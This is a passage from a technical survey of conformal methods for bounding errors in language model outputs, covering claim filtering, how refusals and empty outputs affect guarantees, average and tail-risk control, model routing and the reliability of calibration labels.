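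When language models of many sizes rated claims, numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones, and averaging several ratings helped. Showing the scorer the reference text also let the filter keep more true claims. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or highlight evidence did not consistently help. Using a larger model did not consistently help either, since larger Llama models scored claims better than smaller ones, but larger Qwen3 models did worse on biographies.

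Chen and colleagues also tested entailment models, which are small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or beat the language models as a scorer.

Chen and colleagues say that scoring claims with a language model, including gpt-oss-20b, takes more than 100 times as much computation as using the entailment model. But their own estimates for 2,000 tokens give a ratio of only about 29 for gpt-oss-20b (1.44 × 10¹³ operations, against 4.9 × 10¹¹ for the entailment model) and about 67 for Qwen3-8B. The ratio exceeds 100 only for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Averaging several ratings per claim would increase the language models' computation beyond these figures. Even a 29-fold saving matters, because the system has to score every claim in every response.

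### Learning a score from labelled data

A user can combine several scorers instead of choosing one. Cherian and colleagues developed conditional boosting, which learns a weight for each score so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. For medical questions, they combined four scores: frequency, position in the response, the model's stated probability that the claim is correct, and the probability it assigned to the letter "T" when asked to mark the claim true or false.

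The method repeats these steps on labelled data that it will not use for the final calibration:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Calibrate the filter on one part with the current weights.
3. Count the claims it keeps on the other part.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that raises the count.

Step 4 requires the count to change smoothly with the weights, but each claim is either kept or deleted, so Cherian and colleagues replace this sharp cutoff with a smooth curve during training. They also have to account for the threshold, which moves whenever the weights change. The threshold comes from a quantile regression whose fitted function passes exactly through a few of the calibration scores. Those scores determine the threshold, so its rate of change can be calculated from theirs.

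This learned combination is the improved score that kept 39% of claims in the medical test, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone. Some of that gain could come from using four scores instead of one, but learning the weights also helped. In a separate comparison, learned weights kept substantially more claims than equal weights.

The method is "conditional" because it calibrates with the prompt-dependent threshold during training. An earlier method, ConfTr, adjusts the score using a single threshold, which can improve the average while making results worse on difficult cases. In a test by Cherian and colleagues on artificial numerical data, ConfTr sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the data varied most. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target throughout.

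### Why the scorer needs its own data

Cherian and colleagues tuned the weights on 1,421 medical questions and calibrated on different ones. If they had used the same questions for both, the scorer would have fitted the calibration labels better than the labels of new responses, so the scores would not have been exchangeable.

In the extreme case, a scorer memorises the calibration labels. It gives 0 to every false calibration claim, 1 to every true one, and 0.5 to any claim outside the calibration set. The highest-scoring false claim in each calibration response scores 0, so the threshold is 0. The filter keeps every claim in every new response, so the error rate is the same as with no filter.

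Choosing among ready-made scorers causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose every response has one false claim, and a user calibrates 20 random scorers on the same 100 responses with α = 0.1. Each scorer alone has an average error rate just under 10%. If the user picks the scorer with the lowest threshold because it deletes the least, its error rate on new responses averages about 16%. Its threshold is lowest only by luck, and it lets through more false claims as well as more true ones.

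Choosing the scorer on separate labelled data avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases for calibration. A user can instead compare scorers on the calibration data with a method that corrects for multiple comparisons, such as *Learn then Test*.

### Why an empty answer counts as correct

Conformal factuality counts an output with no claims as correct, and Cherian and colleagues likewise require such an output to have zero loss. Both proofs need this kind of rule because a strict enough threshold must make every response count as correct, however bad the scorer is.

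The user may see a sentence instead of a blank. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, filtering removed every claim from GPT-4's biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera. They had instructed GPT-4 to write that it did not know enough when no claims remained, so the final text expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

Counting these outputs as correct changes what the error rate means for someone who receives an actual answer. All errors occur in non-empty outputs, so

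P(error) = P(non-empty) × P(error | non-empty).

If P(error) is at most α, then

P(error | non-empty) ≤ α / P(non-empty).

With α = 0.1 and 60% of outputs empty, the error rate among non-empty outputs can be as high as 0.1/0.4 = 25%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the guarantee allows an average of 100 to contain an error, and all of these must be among the 400 non-empty outputs because empty ones count as correct.

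| Share of outputs that are empty | Highest error rate allowed among the rest, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% |

These limits are often close to the actual error rates, because conformal factuality deletes little more than it needs to. If every original response contains a false claim, the overall error rate is at least α − 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration responses and 60% of outputs empty, the error rate among the non-empty outputs is then between 24.7% and 25%. With 20 claims per response, the random scorer leaves about half of its outputs empty, and about 20% of the non-empty ones contain a false claim.

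### Measuring what the filter leaves

A test that reports only correctness will therefore favour a filter that returns nothing. Chen and colleagues propose four further measures:

- The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty outputs without a false claim. In the example with 60% empty outputs, overall correctness is 90% but non-vacuous factuality can be as low as 75%.
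- Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question. An output that keeps one trivial claim is non-empty but fails this test.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, calculated only for responses that contained enough information before filtering. It separates what the filter removed from what the model never wrote.

They applied these measures to biographies, mathematics problems and Google queries, with GPT-5-nano judging whether the information was sufficient. At high correctness targets, the filter often returned empty outputs and kept few of the true claims, whichever scorer they used. Since the reference text always contained the answer, an empty output was a failure rather than a sensible refusal.

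On mathematics problems and Google queries, conditional sufficient correctness was clearly higher than sufficient correctness, so some of the unhelpful outputs were already inadequate before filtering. A better scorer could not have fixed those outputs, because a filter never adds information.

### What posterior sampling guarantees about its answers

Some methods choose which whole responses to issue. One of these, the posterior sampling method of Emmenegger and colleagues, picks at random from an explicit refusal and the responses that pass a threshold. Their theorem limits the average loss over all outputs, and a refusal has zero loss. The theorem therefore limits the probability that the system issues an answer containing a false claim, but not the probability that an answer contains a false claim given that it was issued.

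Suppose a system samples ten responses and gives refusal a 5% weight, and three responses pass the threshold, one of which contains a false claim. The system picks the flawed response 28% of the time and refuses 15% of the time, so 33% of the answers it gives are flawed. The theorem averages the 28% rate, which counts refusals as correct, rather than the 33% rate that applies to users who get an answer.

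The method scores a response by multiplying the ratings of its claims. The product resembles a probability that the whole response is correct, but the proof does not need it to be one. For each calibration prompt, Emmenegger and colleagues calculate the chance of picking a flawed response at every threshold. This chance can rise when a stricter threshold removes a correct response and leaves a flawed one, so they replace the chance at each threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the average of these values across prompts, with one extra case counted as a certain error, is at most α. The guarantee follows from exchangeability, and the scores only determine which responses pass.

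Emmenegger and colleagues also give a separate, idealised result that does require true probabilities. If each rating were the exact probability that a claim is correct given that the earlier ones are, and if later ratings revealed nothing about earlier claims, a threshold of 1−α would need no calibration. At most a share α of the issued answers, meaning those that pass the threshold, would then contain a false claim. They present this result only as motivation, since real scores are far from meeting these conditions.

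In experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, the biographies that posterior sampling issued were slightly less likely to be free of false claims than the non-empty outputs of conformal factuality. At strict targets, GPT-5.4, used as a judge, rated the issued biographies above the filtered ones, but the filtered ones had the higher average when refusals were counted. On mathematics problems, posterior sampling gave complete solutions more often than conformal factuality at strict targets, even with refusals counted as failures.

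### Selecting answers from a batch

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) controls the share of errors among the outputs that a system selects for use. "Alignment" means meeting a standard the user sets, such as agreement with a reference answer. The method selects some outputs from a new batch without changing them and leaves the rest for a person to check.

The user trains a predictor on one set of labelled outputs to estimate whether an output is acceptable. For any cutoff on the predictor's score, the user then counts the unacceptable outputs above it in a second labelled set, the calibration set, to estimate how many unacceptable outputs will score above it in the new batch.

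Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs and 500 new ones, and 39 unacceptable calibration outputs score above a cutoff. Adding one to each count for caution gives 40 per 1,000, so we expect 20 unacceptable outputs above the cutoff in the new batch. If 200 new outputs score above the cutoff, the estimated unacceptable share is 20/200, or 10%. The method uses the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is at most α. Gui and colleagues express the same rule through p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to select from many hypothesis tests.

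The guarantee limits the false discovery rate:

E[unacceptable outputs selected / outputs selected] ≤ α,

where the fraction counts as zero if the method selects nothing. As with the other methods, the predictor can be poor without affecting the guarantee, and the expectation averages over calibration sets and new batches.

In a large batch with many selected outputs, withheld outputs no longer lower the error rate. But in a batch of one, the fraction of selected outputs that are unacceptable is 1 if the method selects an unacceptable output and 0 otherwise. The guarantee then limits only the probability that the method selects the output and the output is unacceptable, as in conformal factuality. If the system withholds 60% of single outputs, up to 25% of those it issues can be unacceptable at α = 0.1.

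The average also gives every batch the same weight, however many outputs it contributes. If half of the batches select 10 outputs with no errors and the other half select 200 with 40 errors, the false discovery rate is 10%, but 19% of all selected outputs are wrong. Gui and colleagues considered limiting the share of errors among all selected outputs instead. They note that no method can control this share when every output is unacceptable, since any selection would then be an error.

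In tests on question answering and chest X-ray reports, the method kept the false discovery rate at or below its target. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, it selected about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from OPT-13B, which was wrong about twice as often. A few hundred labelled examples were generally enough. Selecting answers whenever the model's own probability of being right was at least 1−α exceeded the target error rate α and still found fewer acceptable answers, so the model's stated confidence was not a usable substitute for calibration.

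### Testing the error rate among issued answers

An operator who answers prompts one at a time can apply the binomial test to non-empty outputs only. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the calibration cases are independent, the non-empty calibration outputs are a fair sample of the non-empty outputs users will receive. If there are 100 of them and at most 4 contain a false claim, the operator can certify with 95% confidence that the error rate among non-empty outputs is at most 10%. When 60% of outputs are empty, collecting 100 non-empty ones takes about 250 prompts, but the empty ones don't need labels. An operator who tries several thresholds has to correct for multiple testing.

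This test can fail at every threshold, because deleting more claims no longer guarantees a correct output. With the random scorer, a very strict threshold leaves at most one claim in nearly every response. Since 3 of the 20 claims are false, about 15% of the non-empty outputs are still wrong, and no stricter threshold lowers that to 10%. A random scorer can meet every target only if empty answers count as correct.

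## Bounding average and tail loss instead of the chance of any error (2025 and 2026)

Most of the guarantees so far treat an output as either right or wrong, so a biography with one false claim out of ten fails just as one with ten does. An alternative is to use a graded loss and bound a summary of it, as Bates and colleagues did for prediction sets in 2021. The summary can be the average loss over all cases or over only the worst ones.

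### A threshold for an average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction to any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The user computes the average calibration loss at each threshold and picks the least strict threshold for which

n/(n+1) × average calibration loss + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

This gives a marginal guarantee that the expected loss on a new case is at most α.

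Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, the loss runs from 0 to 1, and α = 0.1. The condition becomes 0.99 × average + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so the calibration losses must sum to at most 9, an average of about 0.091. If each loss is 0 or 1, at most nine cases can fail, and split conformal prediction would choose the same threshold.

The proof compares this threshold with one that the user cannot compute.

1. Imagine that the user also knew the losses of the new case. Take the least strict threshold at which the average over all n+1 cases is at most α.
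2. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that threshold equals the average, which is at most α.
3. The real user does not know the new loss and counts it as B, the worst possible value. This makes the condition harder to meet, so the real threshold is at least as strict as the imaginary one.
4. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

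The proof also requires a threshold strict enough to keep every case's loss at or below α. A claim filter meets this condition if an empty response counts as zero loss.

The term B/(n+1) is small when losses lie between 0 and 1, but it can dominate when rare errors carry very large losses. In the brain-scan example, where a missed stroke has a loss of 100, a target average of 1 requires at least 99 calibration cases, even if all of them have zero loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) if the cases are independent, losses are never negative and a continuity condition holds. With 99 cases, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the expected loss lies between 0.08 and 0.1.

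They tested the method on Google queries from Natural Questions, with a system that extracts candidate answers from Wikipedia. The loss was one minus the best word-overlap score (F1) between any answer in the returned set and any reference answer. With 2,500 calibration questions and a target of 0.3, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The loss depends only on the best answer in the set, so the reader still has to work out which answer that is.

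### The same error rate can describe very different systems

Two hypothetical systems each write ten claims per response. System A makes one false claim in every response. In system B, nine responses out of ten are entirely true and the tenth is entirely false. Both systems get 10% of their claims wrong.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a response contains any false claim | 100% | 10% |
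| Average share of false claims | 10% | 10% |
| Average share in the worst half of responses | 10% | 20% |
| Average share in the worst tenth of responses | 10% | 100% |

Only system B passes a 10% limit on the chance of any false claim, the kind of limit used in conformal factuality. Both systems pass a 10% limit on the average share of false claims, but only system A passes a 20% limit on the average share in the worst tenth of responses.

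The right limit depends on how the output is used. System A may suit someone who reads many responses for a general impression, since no single response is badly wrong. If one false step ruins a calculation, system A is useless, while system B works nine times out of ten. System B may be more dangerous if the user cannot recognise a fabricated response and acts on it.

An average share also gives each response the same weight regardless of length, just as the false discovery rate does with batches. If longer responses have a larger share of false claims, the share across all responses combined can be well above the target. Empty responses lower the average. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, uses the share of false claims among those kept as its loss and sets it to zero when the filter removes everything. As with the chance of an error, the average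 among non-empty responses can then be higher than the target.

### When a stricter filter makes the loss worse

Another drawback of the share of false claims among those kept is that it can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, a response might have four claims that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, of which only the one at 0.9 is false. Keeping all four gives a false share of 25%. As the filter deletes the true claims, starting with the lowest-scoring, the share rises to 33%, then 50%, then 100%. It falls to zero only when the filter deletes the false claim too, leaving nothing.

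Step 4 of the proof fails for such a loss because the threshold may be stricter than the imaginary one and still have a higher loss.

Dividing by the number of claims the model originally wrote solves the problem, because deleting a claim never raises the loss. But the guarantee is weaker, since a filter that keeps two of twenty claims, both false, has a loss of 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a counterexample showing how badly the plain rule can fail. At every threshold except the strictest, each case's loss is drawn independently and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At the strictest threshold, the loss is always 0. The rule picks the least strict threshold with a low average calibration loss. If there are enough thresholds, one will have a low average by luck, but the expected loss on a new case at that threshold will still be p.

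Suppose there are 19 calibration cases, α = 0.2 and p = 0.5. A threshold passes if at most 3 of the 19 flips give a loss, which happens about 0.2% of the time. With 100 thresholds, the expected loss on a new case is about 0.10, because the rule usually falls back on the strictest threshold. With 1,000 thresholds, it is about 0.45, more than twice the target. Whatever the target, the expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing p close to 1 and adding enough thresholds.

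One remedy, used in posterior sampling, is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The original proof then applies, but the result can be very cautious. In the four-claim example, the replacement loss is 100% at every threshold that keeps at least one claim, as it is for any response whose top-scoring claim is false.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

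In the counterexample, adding or removing a few calibration cases would often change the lucky threshold completely. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a rule whose choice hardly depends on any single case can control a non-monotone loss.

To measure this, we compare two average losses over all n+1 cases. The first average uses, for each case, the threshold chosen from the other n cases. The second uses a single threshold chosen from all n+1 cases. The stability gap is a bound on how far the first average exceeds the second, in expectation. By exchangeability, the first average has the same expectation as the loss on a new case. So if the second average has an expectation of at most α minus the gap, the expected loss on a new case is at most α. For monotone losses, the plain rule has a gap of zero, which gives the original theorem.

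The size of the gap depends on the loss:

- For any loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed list of thresholds, the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of n. With 1,000 independent cases and about 100 thresholds, the formula allows an excess of about 0.075.
- If each case's loss changes gradually with the threshold and the average loss crosses the target steeply and only once, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A claim filter does not meet this condition directly, because a response's loss jumps whenever a claim disappears. Angelopoulos suggests smoothing such losses with random noise.

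He also considers the error rate among the answers a system gives. He assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and α to a withheld answer. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among the given answers is at most α, so withheld answers no longer lower the error rate. The loss is not monotone, because withholding a right answer raises it from 0 to α.

For this loss, the gap is at most 2 × max(α, 1−α) × K/(n+1), where K is the expected value of the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and K = 5, the gap is about 0.009. A good scorer keeps K small, but K can be large if the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds. The quality of the scorer therefore affects this guarantee, although it does not affect the validity of an ordinary conformal guarantee.

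The stated bound on the error rate among given answers also fails to divide the excess in average loss by the share of prompts that get an answer. If the excess is 0.009 and the system answers 40% of prompts, the error rate among its answers can exceed the target by about 2.2 percentage points.

Angelopoulos estimates the gap by resampling the calibration data, a procedure that has no proved guarantee here. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy among the answers given. Accuracy was slightly below the target without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. When the loss was the share of wrongly marked pixels in tumour images, the estimated gap was 0.00007. Both estimates are far smaller than the 0.075 that the general formula allows, so a user who wants a proved guarantee has to accept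 a much larger correction.

### The price of searching many thresholds

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a tighter general bound that needs no estimate of stability. They treat the choice of a threshold as a search through m candidates, each of which might look good by chance. For independent cases and losses between 0 and B, they prove that the plain rule's expected loss is at most α + D, where

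D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

To guarantee α itself, the user runs the rule with α − D as the target. The average loss at the strictest threshold must then be at most α − D. A filter meets this condition if it deletes everything at that threshold and empty responses have zero loss.

| Calibration cases | Excess D, 100 thresholds, B = 1 | Target to use for a 10% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
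| 200 | 0.126 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 8.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.008 | 9.2% |

Using fewer thresholds reduces the excess only a little. With 1,000 cases, cutting the list from 100 thresholds to 10 lowers it from 0.056 to 0.045. Adding more cases helps much more. In the coin-flip example, using 99 calibration cases instead of 19 reduces the chance that any of the 1,000 thresholds passes by luck to less than one in a million.

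Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the plain rule can exceed its target by an amount of order √(ln m / n), so a better proof could improve the constants but not the rate. A different way of choosing the threshold might do better.

The corrections were compared on COCO, a set of photographs in which a program has to find objects. The loss penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. The experiment used 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target of 0.33.

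| Method | Splits with test loss above the target | Average number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 48% | 5.1 |
| Plain rule with the estimated stability correction | 45% | not stated |
| Highest loss at any stricter threshold | 2% | 12.6 |
| Plain rule with target α − D | 1% | 8.7 |

The plain rule's guarantee concerns the average loss, which was close to 0.33 on the test data, so the 48% does not by itself contradict it. The last method's theorem does not cover this experiment, because the method's adjusted target was about 0.29 and even the strictest threshold had an average loss of about 0.32. The method's average loss stayed below 0.33 because the fallback threshold's average loss was also below 0.33.

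A third paper, *Conformal Policy Control*, changes the direction of the search. Its rule starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it only as long as every threshold on the way meets the target. This keeps the rule from selecting an isolated threshold that meets the target by chance. In the coin-flip example with 19 cases and 1,000 thresholds, the expected loss falls from 0.45 to about 0.001. The finite-sample guarantee still requires smooth losses and a form of stability, meaning that replacing one case has little effect on the result. On answers to medical questions, the method kept more true claims than existing methods and controlled the share of false claims more tightly.

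### Limiting the worst cases

All of these methods bound an average, so they do not distinguish system A from system B. One way to limit bad cases is to bound a percentile of the loss, such as the level that 90% of responses do not exceed, known in finance as the value-at-risk. A conformal method can control it by replacing each response's loss with 1 if that loss exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. But a percentile does not measure how bad the cases beyond it are. In system B, the 90th percentile of the false share is zero, although the remaining tenth of responses are entirely false.

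Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the losses beyond a given percentile. At level 0.9, it is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, shown in the last row of the table comparing the two systems.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to limit toxic language. Human ratings define the loss, but people cannot rate each response before the user sees it, so the filter relies on a program's toxicity score.

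1. For each calibration prompt, collect candidate responses with the sampling loop of conformal language modeling.
2. Score every candidate with the program and have people rate it.
3. For each possible threshold, keep the candidates whose machine score is below it. The loss is the worst human rating among those kept, or zero if none remain.
4. Estimate the CVaR of these losses across prompts and add a safety margin. Choose the most permissive threshold at which the result is at most α, provided that it is also at most α at every stricter threshold.

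Since the loss is the worst rating in the set, the system can return any of the remaining candidates. The loss is also monotone, because removing candidates can never raise the worst rating. The guarantee has the two-layer form:

P(CVaR of the human ratings ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ.

The CVaR accounts for randomness in the prompt, the model's responses, and the raters' judgments, which may vary even for the same text. As with other scorers, a poor machine score does not affect the guarantee but makes the filter reject more harmless responses.

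The main theorem is asymptotic. Its safety margin comes from a normal approximation, so the confidence approaches 1−δ only as the number of calibration prompts grows. Chen and colleagues also describe two margins that are valid for any number of prompts, at least when the losses have a continuous distribution. The simpler one uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of losses can be from the true one. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.75 percentage points, so the method must assign the maximum loss to the worst 1.75% of cases. If toxicity runs from 0 to 1, this alone adds 0.175 to the bound on the average of the worst 10%, and the method can't meet any target below that. The other margin, based on the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter at the extremes.

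### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to write toxic text. They used LLaMA 2 7B to generate 40 responses to each prompt and kept at most 32 of them. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They set targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases, with 95% confidence.

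The "human" ratings of these responses came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, not from people. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify that the team had retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the retrained version. The experiment therefore tests how the method handles disagreement between two scorers, but not how it handles the inconsistency of real raters.

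All three margins kept the measured CVaR below the target on average. The normal approximation came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples to find an acceptable response, and its advantage grew as the tail became smaller. A higher correlation between the scores also reduced the number of samples. The team repeated the test 15 times for two of the margins and only 3 times for Berk–Jones, which is slow to compute. A method that fails in 5% of calibration sets would fail less than once in 15 trials on average, so these tests provide little evidence of whether the 95% confidence is accurate.

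To save computation at deployment, Chen and colleagues suggest sampling responses until one scores below the threshold. This differs slightly from the procedure they calibrated, which counts a prompt with no acceptable candidate as a refusal with zero loss. A system that keeps sampling will eventually answer such a prompt, and the answer may be toxic.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, found a way to bound CVaR for any number of cases without a normal approximation, provided that the loss is monotone. Their guarantee is marginal, so it has no separate confidence level. For a loss L and any fixed number t, the average of

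t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − level)

is at least as large as the CVaR. This expression is also monotone, so the user can apply ordinary conformal risk control to it. The guarantee holds for any t chosen without the calibration data, but a good choice makes the bound tighter.

The drawback is a much larger maximum loss. For the worst 10% of cases and t = 0.2, a loss of 1 becomes 0.2 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2. With 99 calibration cases and a CVaR target of 0.3, the amounts by which losses exceed 0.2 can total at most 0.2. With 999 cases, they can total 9.2, more than four times as much per case. Yeh and colleagues tested the method on tumour images and battery trading, not on language models.

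### Trading one model's strengths against another's

The loss can also be the difference between two systems. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a Primary model, which is cheap or especially helpful, with a Guardian, a model or person that is more accurate or more cautious. For each multiple-choice question, the Primary scores every option, and the system keeps those within λ of the top score. If only one option remains, the system returns it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses from the remaining options.

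The loss is the Guardian's highest score among all options minus its highest score among those still on the list. A larger λ keeps more options, so the loss never rises with λ, and conformal risk control finds the smallest λ with an expected loss of at most α. The guarantee therefore limits the system's expected loss relative to always using the Guardian, but not the Guardian's own errors.

The first test used 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1-nano as the Primary and GPT-4.1 as the Guardian. The loss was 1 if GPT-4.1 would have answered correctly but the right option was no longer on the list. The results are averages over 30 random splits, each with 400 calibration questions.

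| Policy | Accuracy | Accuracy of random routing at the same cost | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 55.9% | – | $0.03 | 0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 63.2% | $0.19 | 28% |
| α = 0.10 | 76.6% | 73.5% | $0.41 | 62% |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% | 79.0% | $0.52 | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 83.3% | – | $0.62 | 100% |

At α = 0.10, accuracy was 6.7 percentage points below that of GPT-4.1 alone, a smaller drop than the 10 points allowed. One reason is that the loss leaves out questions that the combined system gets right and GPT-4.1 alone gets wrong. At α = 0.25, choosing randomly between the models did slightly better at the same cost, so calibration alone does not make the routing efficient. Letting GPT-4.1 choose from all four options, including those the smaller model had ruled out, raised accuracy at α = 0.10 to 78.5% at a cost of $0.42.

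The second test involved a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. Overman and Bayati selected 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each with two responses, where the more helpful response was also the less safe one. Annotators had rated the severity of each response's safety violation from 0 to 3. The Primary was GPT-4.1, which scored the responses for helpfulness, and the Guardian was a rule that picked the response with the lower severity rating. The controlled quantity was the average difference in severity rating between the chosen response and the safer one.

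At α = 0.30, the average excess severity was 0.245, compared with 0.676 for the Primary alone. The system chose the more helpful response for 32.5% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the Primary and 15.6% for the Guardian. It sent 72% of prompts to the Guardian, which relied on the annotators' labels in this test, so a real service would need a person or another model to judge safety on that share of prompts.

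An average excess of 0.3 could mean that three prompts in ten get a response one level worse than necessary, or that one in ten gets a response three levels worse. An operator who considers the second outcome unacceptable could assign a much larger loss to the highest level or bound the CVaR instead. Either change would require more calibration cases.

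## What the calibration labels measure and what follows when they are wrong (2023 to 2026)

All of these losses depend on labels that a person or a program assigned to the calibration responses. In the theorems, those labels define what counts as an error. If a filter comes with a guarantee that at most 10% of its outputs contain a false claim, "false" means that the same labelling procedure would have marked the claim as false, had anyone applied it to the new response.

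Quach and colleagues list among their assumptions that the admission function, which accepts or rejects responses, is a good proxy for quality. Their guarantee is meaningful only if this assumption holds. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their theorem holds for any definition of entailment, whether experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker apply it.

Researchers rarely detect a bad labeling procedure through experiments, because they usually label the test responses the same way as the calibration responses. If a labeling program misses half of all false claims during calibration, it misses half of them in the test too, and measured correctness still matches the target.

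### What counted as correct in the main studies

| Study | Material | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports | CheXbert, a program that reads reports, gives the same 14 labels to the generated report and the radiologist's |
| Quach and colleagues | News summaries | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) with a human-written summary of at least 0.35 |
| Quach and colleagues | Sentences from reports and summaries | Word overlap with a reference sentence of at least 0.4 |
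| Quach and colleagues | Trivia answers | Exact match with a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Claims in biographies, answers and mathematics | The researchers judged the claim factual or subjective |
| Cherian and colleagues | Claims in medical answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo found support for the claim in a reference answer |
| Cherian and colleagues | Claims in biographies | A language model found support for the claim in Wikipedia passages |

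Word overlap can accept a sentence that contradicts the radiologist's and reject one that agrees with it. If the radiologist wrote "There is no pulmonary edema" and the model wrote "There is pulmonary edema", the ROUGE-L score would be about 0.89, far above the cutoff of 0.4. "No cardiomegaly" and "The heart is of normal size" mean nearly the same thing but score zero. The rule for whole X-ray reports rejects a report for a single mismatch among the 14 labels, but it ignores any mistake that does not affect those labels.

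Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They checked facts with Google and counted both factual and subjective claims as correct. A biography that calls a minor guitarist "legendary" could therefore pass as free of errors, while a true fact too obscure for them to verify would count as an error. They did the labelling themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They finished labelling before running their experiments so that the results could not influence the labels.

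In the medical test by Cherian and colleagues, a language model wrote some of the reference answers. K-QA, one of the four question sets, has 1,077 questions, and physicians answered only 201 of them. A false claim counts as true if the reference answer contains the same misconception, and a correct claim counts as an error if the reference answer leaves it out. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filtered text goes beyond the reference answer, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also wrote the responses.

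### When annotators disagree

A generated X-ray report may pass against one radiologist's reference and fail against another's, so its label is partly random. If each response gets its label from one randomly chosen annotator, then

P(error) = average, over responses, of the share of annotators who would reject the response.

An error rate of 10% can therefore mean that each response would offend one annotator in ten, or that one response in ten is so bad that everyone would reject it. The table shows how the rule for combining annotators' opinions changes the error rate in each case, assuming that they judge independently.

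| Labelling rule | Each response rejected by 10% of annotators | One response in ten rejected by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10% |
| Wrong if any of three objects | 27.1% | 10% |

Quach and colleagues consider the most reliable label to be the judgement of real users or a majority vote among annotators with clear guidelines. A vote removes much of the randomness, but the guarantee then covers only the majority's opinion. If 40% of people would reject each response, a large panel would almost always accept it, and the measured error rate would be close to zero even though a randomly chosen user would object 40% of the time.

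If one person labels the whole calibration set, the guarantee applies to that person's standards alone, whereas the tail-risk guarantee averages over raters.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a language model fails to pick the response that people prefer. It assumes that each prompt has exactly one such response, so it does not account for disagreement.

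### What a lenient judge costs

A lenient judge, whether a person or a program, sometimes passes outputs that are wrong. To see how much this matters, split the wrong outputs into those the judge flags and those it passes:

P(wrong) = P(wrong and flagged) + P(wrong and passed) ≤ α + P(wrong and passed).

Calibration keeps the probability of any flag from the judge at or below α, so the true error rate is at most α plus the probability that an output is wrong and the judge passes it.

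Suppose α = 0.1 and 8% of the outputs that the judge passes are wrong. If the judge flags 10% of outputs and passes 90%, wrong outputs that it passes make up 0.08 × 0.9 = 7.2% of the total. The true error rate can then be as high as 17.2%, if every flagged output is also wrong. To bring that limit back to 10%, the user would have to set α at about 0.02, assuming that the 8% does not change under the stricter threshold.

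A small error rate on individual claims can produce a larger error rate on whole responses. If a response keeps ten claims and each claim that the judge passes has an independent 0.8% chance of being false, about 8% of the passed responses contain a false claim.

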